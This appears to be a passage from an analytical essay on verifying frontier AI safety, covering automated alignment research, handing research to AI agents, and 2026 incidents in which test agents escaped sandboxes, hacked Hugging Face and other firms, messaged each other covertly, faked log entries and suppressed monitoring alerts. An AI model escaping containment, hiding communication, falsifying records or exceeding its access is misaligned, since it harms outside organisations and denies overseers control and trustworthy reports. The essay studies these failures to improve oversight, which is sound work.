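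Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on open-ended research of that kind. They gave the agent, which was based on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, separate credit for running experiments, and internet access. The teams that wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions. Acting as conference reviewers, they scored the agent's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Repeating one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

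The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

The agents had instructions to get feedback from AI reviewers as they worked. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So AI systems could recognise faults in research that AI systems could not fix, which gives some support to Christiano's view.

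This support is limited because the papers' faults were fairly easy to see. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Wentworth would be more worried by a wrong paper that convinced its reviewers, and an experiment in which every paper fails cannot show how often that happens. These reviewers were also unusually well qualified, since they had already answered the question themselves. A developer that uses AI to do new research will not have reviewers like that.

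*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues for first automating the alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, then using the results to help automate the more conceptual part. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that it is somewhat reassuring that other sciences have similar problems with evaluation, because companies that want to automate those sciences will have good commercial reasons to solve them. The essay also notes that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that the solutions may come too late to be useful for alignment.

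### Letting AI systems do the checking

People may run out of time to check AI work before it becomes too hard for them to check. Clymer, whose paper with colleagues sorts safety arguments into four categories, imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. Even if checking took only a tenth as long as the work, 500 people would have to spend eight hours a day on it. A researcher who had to approve all this work would mostly be approving things she had not examined.

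Clymer therefore wants human researchers to prepare to hand the work over safely, which he calls passing the buck to AI. A developer could ask AI agents to build a safe superintelligence, to build a somewhat more capable successor, or just to advise on whether to defer to them. He asks only whether handing over the work would be safer than keeping people in charge, since people also make mistakes, leak secrets and stop paying attention to alarms.

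The agents would have to be at least as good as human experts at the relevant work, which Clymer expects to be fairly easy to test. They would also have to behave as safely after the handover as they did before it. He suggests several grounds for believing this, which a developer could combine:

- The agents are not faking good behaviour, and their new work is similar to work on which people have tested them.
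- The agents monitor each other, so one that wants to misbehave has to win over the others before any of them raises an alarm. Clymer compares this to a dictator whom nearly everyone hates, but who stays in power because his opponents cannot coordinate.
- AI agents have already done the equivalent of several years' research on whether to hand over, under supervision, and more human effort would add little. People read samples of the record and plant errors in it to find out whether their monitoring works.
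- The agents have incentives to behave well, much as employees do.

The handover could also happen in stages. Agents that can do three months of an expert's work might create and test agents that can do six months' worth, and those might create agents that can do a year's worth. Each generation would only have to judge a slightly more capable one. After seven doublings, the agents could do 32 years' worth. If each step had a 5% chance of introducing a fault that nobody corrected, the chance of getting through all seven without one would be about 70%. Clymer hopes for better odds, because agents that are still well-behaved would look for such faults and repair them, but he says he doesn't know whether they would succeed. He offers the scheme mainly as an illustration and expects real developers to do something less tidy.

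Yudkowsky objects to the starting point, asking how people who cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could get an AI system that they are justified in trusting to tell them. He imagines a foundation that runs essay contests to find out what it has got wrong about AI, with judges who always give the prize to an essay saying that the danger is even smaller than the foundation thought. An AI system trained on the judges' decisions would learn to write reassuring essays. In general, he says, people can train a system to solve a problem if they can check whether it has been solved, but training will tend to produce a system that exploits any flaws in their checks.

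Clymer replies that people can check whether an agent changes its mind in response to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people they know, without having to judge its conclusions. If it does, and it is not faking, he expects its conclusions after a great deal of work to be about as good as the ones those people would have reached with the same amount of work. This does address the example of the foundation, since its judges might be able to recognise careful reasoning about a familiar subject even if they dislike where it leads on AI. But it assumes that an agent that reasons well where people can follow will also reason well where they can't.

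That assumption could fail without any deception. One reader imagined a kind and well-behaved musician who is put in charge of the economy and ruins it. His kindness was real, but it did not make him good at economics. An agent could likewise be honest in every test and then make bad judgements about its successor, the kind of failure *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes.

The assumption can also fail if agents fake good behaviour. Clymer agrees with his critics on much of this, and says that stopping the first agents from faking is the main problem people have to solve. His proposal would greatly reduce what people need to check, but they would still need to check for hidden aims, for which nobody has a reliable test. He thinks researchers can make progress on this by experiment. A critic asked what they would do when they caught an agent scheming, since training it to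 stop might only teach it to hide its scheming better.

Another participant suggested discarding the agent and training a new one by a different method, so that the detector is used only to accept or reject agents, not to train them. Suppose half the available training methods produce an agent that fakes, and a detector catches 80% of such agents and never flags an honest one. If the developer rejects every agent the detector flags, the chance that an accepted agent is faking falls from one in two to one in six. If the developer instead trains the flagged agents until the detector no longer flags them, and they learn only to hide their faking, the chance stays at one in two. Rejection is better, but one in six is still far too high for agents that are about to take over the company's research, and repeated selection would still favour agents that hide well.

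AI checkers can also share the weaknesses of the systems they check. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents and the monitor that reviewed their code and records were all based on Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The 39 cases are evidence that a model will report on copies of itself, but they don't show how many cases the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

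An AI checker is more useful to the designer when it points to particular faults than when it only reports that a system is safe. If it reports that line 212 of a program sends customer records to an outside address, she or a programmer can check that line, so it hardly matters whether she trusts the checker. If it reports no faults, she has to know how good it is at finding them. She can estimate this by planting faults and counting how many it reports, but the estimate covers only the kinds of fault that someone on her team could think of.

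## Whether a system can be run safely in order to check it

Whoever checks a frontier model, somebody nearly always has to run it. Testers give it tasks, auditors repeat those tasks, and a probe reads the activity of a network that is busy producing text. Taken strictly, a rule against running unverified systems therefore seems to forbid its own remedy:

1. A developer may run a system only after verifying that it is safe to run.
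2. For frontier models, nearly all the evidence that could verify this comes from running them.
3. So the developer cannot get the evidence it needs without breaking the rule.

This argument is consistent, and Cohen accepts its conclusion for the agents he worries about. He would wait until somebody finds another kind of evidence. People who want to use frontier models sooner have to dispute one of the first two statements. The second would be false if developers could prove a model safe, which they can't yet do. The first treats all ways of running a model alike, but a model that answers 50 questions on a sealed computer can do far less harm than the same model managing a hospital's records. A more sensible rule would let developers run a system under given conditions once they have good evidence that it is safe under those conditions.

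Under that rule, a developer can build up evidence in stages. It might use sandbox tests to justify an internal trial, and the trial to justify a public release. But it has no evidence from the system's earlier behavior to justify the first sandbox test.

### Rules that apply only to release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues against the simplest solution, which is to apply the rule only to public release and let developers run their models freely until then. Testing before release makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger their users. But a powerful AI model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. Thieves may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue aims that nobody intended, possibly even during training.

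METR adds that training is harder to reverse than use. A developer can end misuse by customers by withdrawing a model from the public, but someone can still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before they build anything more powerful, to monitor internal use, and to publish how they decide when to scale up. It also wants them to keep testing before release, which it considers probably necessary but insufficient.

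If METR is right, a developer can fully comply with a rule about deployment and still cause the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent. The rule might even increase the danger, because it encourages more and harder tests, and testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already went further than a deployment rule. It requires safeguards during development once a model under development reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But OpenAI did not determine that Astra might have reached that threshold until 7 August 2026, several weeks after less capable models had broken into Hugging Face.

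### Where the first evidence could come from

METR's own answer is that developers should forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and not build a model that their safeguards can't handle. This depends on good forecasts, and *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper that OpenAI published, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A developer could also correctly forecast that a model will be good at hacking without knowing whether it will hack anyone unasked.

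Developers can also check a model during training. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when a model in training beats the previous best score on general benchmarks. This works if dangerous behaviour develops slowly enough for the tests to catch it. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every five days during a 60-day training run and takes three days to test each one. If training continues during the tests, the model can be eight days ahead of the last cleared checkpoint. Pausing training for each test would shorten the gap but add 36 days to the run. Using benchmark scores to decide when to test also requires the scores to rise as the model becomes more dangerous, but a model might become much more willing to break rules without scoring any higher.

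Isolation seems to offer a better starting point, because engineers can examine a sandbox before they put anything in it. But they still have to assume that it can contain the system they will put inside. The most convincing way to test this is to have very capable models try to escape, as OpenAI now does. Those models also have to be contained during the test, however, and engineers learn little from them about a future model that is better at escaping. Isolation also prevents engineers from observing how a model behaves with access to whatever it has been cut off from, such as the internet.

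The developer could instead increase capability in small steps, so that each new model is only slightly stronger than one it already understands. If each step carried a 1% chance of a serious escape, 20 steps would carry about an 18% chance of at least one. So small steps don't necessarily make an escape less likely, but they should make the first one less harmful, because the escaped model will be only a little more capable than models people have already contained. This benefit depends on measuring the steps correctly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model mainly responsible for the break-in as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so measured by scale, it would have been hardly a step at all.

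Finally, a developer can study weaker models and infer how a stronger one will behave, as OpenAI did in August while its largest run was on hold. The inference fails if the stronger model differs in a relevant way. The models before OpenAI's long-running one stopped at the limits of a sandbox, so their long record of good behaviour would have been a misleading guide to how the long-running model would behave.

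In practice, developers combine these methods, and the incidents of 2026 put most of the assumptions to the test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that were stuck got out of their isolated environment and searched other companies' computers for answers. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

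The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some agents identified this as wrong and refused to take part. OpenAI says that the break-in affected none of its customers' data and did not improve the agents' scores. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it learned who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

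The warning signs went back two months. An agent left a note for other agents during a training run on 12 May, and another gained unintended internet access on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and to act. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated separately, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out May and June.

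So checks during training had produced useful evidence, and the company failed to use it. OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the main model, and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common as training went on. The review had the benefit of hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitor specifically to recognise the behaviour seen in the incident. Even so, this is some evidence that there were warning signs in the model's behaviour before the first serious harm.

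The models were also running without many of the safeguards in customers' versions, and OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning did not cover these tests. In an evaluation that OpenAI built afterwards, the models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. If that figure is roughly right, the models were considerably more dangerous in the test than they would have been in the product.

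### Three more organisations

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

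In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online for about an hour. The software ran on 15 real systems, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

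Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that does hundreds of thousands of such runs should expect more cases unless something changes. The rate is also weak evidence about the models' restraint, because Anthropic does not report how many of the runs had an open connection.

There was no isolation for these models to defeat. Telling them that nothing was real made matters worse. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise. The research model, which was the newest, stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. These models did real damage partly because they believed they were being tested, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Telling a model that its targets are imaginary may give testers a better measurement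 of its skill, but it also removes one of the model's reasons for holding back if the sandbox fails.

Anthropic tests models without the usual safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do. It says this is safe only if the test is properly contained, and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened.

Meta had a similar incident. An ITPro headline traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" involving Irregular. Sharing a contractor makes the faults look easier to correct, since one firm can improve its procedures for several customers. It also means that developers who seem to be testing independently can all have their test isolation fail for the same reason.

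### Stopping and starting again

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says that the company also temporarily halted training. Besides its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI stopped other work and restarted it piece by piece as it met new security requirements. OpenAI says that the changes brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

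In September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding what they were doing.

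The exercise was useful, but OpenAI still had to run its models before it knew it could do so safely. To check the sandbox, it told its strongest models to escape, and some of them succeeded. It relied on its monitoring to keep the test safe. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in the monitoring too, in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

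### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

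California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta calls the break-in one of 80 known incidents. That number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

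Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as responding that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also points to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards, and its work with the attorney general's office. His first point both helps and hurts OpenAI. If every laboratory has the problem, carelessness at one company explains less of it, but testing such models is more likely to be dangerous even for developers who are trying to be careful. The point also does not show that OpenAI took enough care after the warnings in May.

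The suit argues that the potential harm to outsiders outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. It does not object to testing as such, so the court may have to consider how safe a test needs to be. Other officials still seem to see release as the dangerous moment. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, although the company never intended to release it.

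### A dangerous use, or faults that developers can fix

These events can be read as showing that testing a frontier model is itself a hazardous use, and that developers should have to justify a test much as they would a product. The people harmed had no part in the tests and had not agreed to them. The developers had deliberately removed safeguards, and the models were among the most capable in existence. OpenAI had another escape in September, after spending weeks strengthening its systems.

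On the other reading, the companies found and fixed ordinary faults, with consequences they could bear. A network connection was open when it should have been closed, nobody was monitoring certain tests, and a team's warning did not reach the people who needed it. These faults can be repaired without a new science of alignment. Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and further work on alignment can overcome this type of risk.

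The best evidence for the optimistic reading is that OpenAI now seems to catch escapes much faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July records through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had studied this incident before the test. The September escape is more convincing because it was new to the monitor, which raised an alarm within 15 minutes. A person began investigating three minutes later.

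That is a real improvement, but it depends on models doing little to hide their behavior. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The developers are also, in effect, the ones calling the harm "bearable". Hugging Face and the companies that Anthropic's models broke into might disagree. They were all lucky that the agents were mostly looking for test answers, because an agent with the same skills that was trying to do damage could have done much more.

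The two readings are partly compatible. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens treat their research as hazardous and still do it, and METR uses the same comparison to argue for security long before release. The designer could accept this and read a plan for a test as carefully as a plan for a release, asking which safeguards will be off, who will be watching, and what the model could reach if the sandbox failed. It remains disputed whether containment will improve faster than models' ability to escape.

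To learn whether models can be tested safely, developers could run the same monitor over the records of successive models. They could then report how many runs in every 1,000 included an escape attempt and how many included a successful escape. The number of reported incidents will not settle the question, because a company that looks harder will find more. If the faults are correctable, successful escapes should become rarer even as models improve, and old causes should not return. If each stronger model finds new ways out as fast as engineers close the old ones, the danger is inherent in testing.

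A second measure compares the time between an escape and the first serious harm with the time staff need to stop the model. In July, the agents took more than a day to go from escape to serious harm, so an alarm within half an hour would have left plenty of time to stop them. If a later model could do the same in 20 minutes, the response that worked in September would barely have begun. Developers could estimate both times by running exercises on imitation targets, with planted escapes that the staff on duty don't know about.

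The inference from weaker models needs its own test. Before its next very large run, a developer could write down what it expects based on its smaller runs, such as how often the model will try to get round a restriction, and later publish how those predictions compared with the results. Several accurate predictions in a row would give the designer a reason to trust the next one. A badly wrong prediction would show her that the developer had started the run without knowing what it was running, even if nothing had gone wrong.

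## Whether outside checkers see enough and are independent enough

When a developer counts its own models' escapes and grades its own predictions, the designer would have better reason to trust the figures if outsiders had checked them. Outsiders examined several developers in 2026, and most of these examiners also published an account of what the companies withheld from them.

### Four companies in one report

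The broadest of these exercises was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes as it works. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR assessed whole companies. It wants to repeat the exercise periodically, so that its timing does not depend on product releases.

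METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

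That must have been unwelcome to all four companies, yet METR was able to publish it. Its agreements gave the companies no right to approve the report, which METR describes as an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company decided which of its own non-public facts could appear, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR, which needs good working relationships with the companies, also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

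A company could also leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public. Suppose 20 companies take part and the assessors find a serious problem at five of them. If three of those five leave silently, the public reads about 17 companies, two of which have a serious problem. The rate appears to be 12% when it is 25%. Readers of METR's report cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

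Companies also choose whether to join. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and none of the three is among METR's named participants. A voluntary scheme may therefore cover the more careful developers best.

Terms can also get worse from one engagement to the next. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A commenter on the Frontier Risk Report thought the basic problem was that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

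### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was much narrower in scope but much more detailed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

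On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search could easily miss an agent that had done something nobody thought to look for. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, from agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other assessors could use this method to test a developer's selection of evidence without relying on the developer's word.

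The investigators could not check everything. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each set of data. They could not question the research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over computers that ran it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the record, but they can't rule it out. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the log to show a command they had not run. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but better fakes would have been harder to find.

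AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time.

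GPT-5.6 Sol was also a suspect, since its copies made up about 5% of the attackers. In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The agent that analysed the episode did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that their analysts lied, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They also say people could not have done the work in the time available without AI. More time on site might have reduced this dependence, though perhaps not by much, because there were so many transcripts.

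Even so, they learned something about the agents' motives. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They had already worked out how to generate the "flags", data meant to prove they had completed their hacking tasks. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. A developer that responded only by hiding its answers better would have left much of the motive in place.

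The agreed scope left out some of what the designer would most want to know. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the warning signs in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were any good. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed the outside checkers to quote 30 of the more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report. The checkers say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

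The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in, and they admit that this affected some of their editing and redaction decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI's terms rather than the investigators. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air accidents, and thought the law should perhaps require it after serious incidents.

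According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants future investigations to go further and find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the cause. This work could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

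### From a pledge to a contract

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both tried smaller versions. METR put a staff member inside Anthropic for three weeks to attack its monitoring of internal agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but had company escorts on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

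Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This fear is reasonable, because an evaluator may need to know how a company trains its models to judge the risk, and may work with a rival the following month. METR has also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

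Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The six METR staff have company computers, office space and the access described earlier. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified without revealing the redacted material. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team may not share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic says it will generally try to share even the models' architecture if an assessment really needs it, subject to internal approval.

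METR has the highest of three tiers of access and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they get less information. Those in the lowest tier answer narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic had to approve the publication of its findings on biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

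OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. The blogger Zvi quotes many of the terms, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* and Mother Jones supply others:

| Assessor | Task and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it; four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
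| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; the first phase covers only that run | Checkpoints, records of the model's work in training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations; six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, evaluations and results, safety case documents, approved researchers | Findings, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
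| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training, to find and correct faults; no length given | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR sets its own priorities within its one training run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI and METR plan a broader study of the company's monitoring but have not yet agreed on its scope. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

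Apollo's rules about talking to OpenAI staff can limit what it learns and what it can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it can verify it independently, for instance from logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so an employee who is worried about her managers might well say nothing.

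### What the critics say and how OpenAI answers

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's four outside assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. Zvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

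The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October were all closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. Korbak now calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni says that during his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. All three researchers argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide.

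OpenAI replies that assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It says they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It adds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's task is narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed.

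Although the dismissed researchers have an obvious grievance, anyone can check their main complaint by comparing the terms with the promise. An employee can usually read internal messages and talk to colleagues without her employer's permission. The lack of standards is a reason to begin cautiously, but Anthropic also had none to follow when it gave METR considerably broader access a month earlier.

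How much this matters to the designer depends on what she needs to know. If she wants to know whether OpenAI's largest training run taught a model to conceal its actions, a narrow study with access to that run's records could be more useful than a broad look at the company. But she couldn't learn from any of the four assignments whether managers overruled a safety team. Six people with broad access can also miss a lot. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. He works for a company that sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigators had the same problem with a single incident.

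### When the developer chooses its checker

A developer that chooses its own checker has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The checker knows this, and may soften a report to keep the work. This can happen even if both act in good faith, since the developer may simply want a checker who understands its business, and the checker may believe that an awkward finding needs more study.

METR takes no money from AI companies for its assessments, although it accepts free use of their models, which it valued at roughly $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its admissions about working relationships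 suggest that dependence on access can influence an evaluator even when money does not.

METR has nonetheless been willing to criticize Anthropic publicly. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected to a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence in its February risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so in at least one case a developer did not punish an evaluator for a critical report.

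Other checkers have closer commercial ties. Anthropic says that an evaluator should have no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially. Yet it is working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Faculty may do excellent work, but it is hard to call it independent by that standard. Zvi thinks Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI looks like contract work, although he also mentions a report that Goodfire turned down an OpenAI offer of more than $5 billion. In January, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in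 evaluating it. This removes one kind of conflict, but the organisation as a whole could still want to be invited back.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how delegated checking can fail even under a powerful regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees paid by aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. Boeing gave the MAX a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Bad sensor readings triggered the system on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

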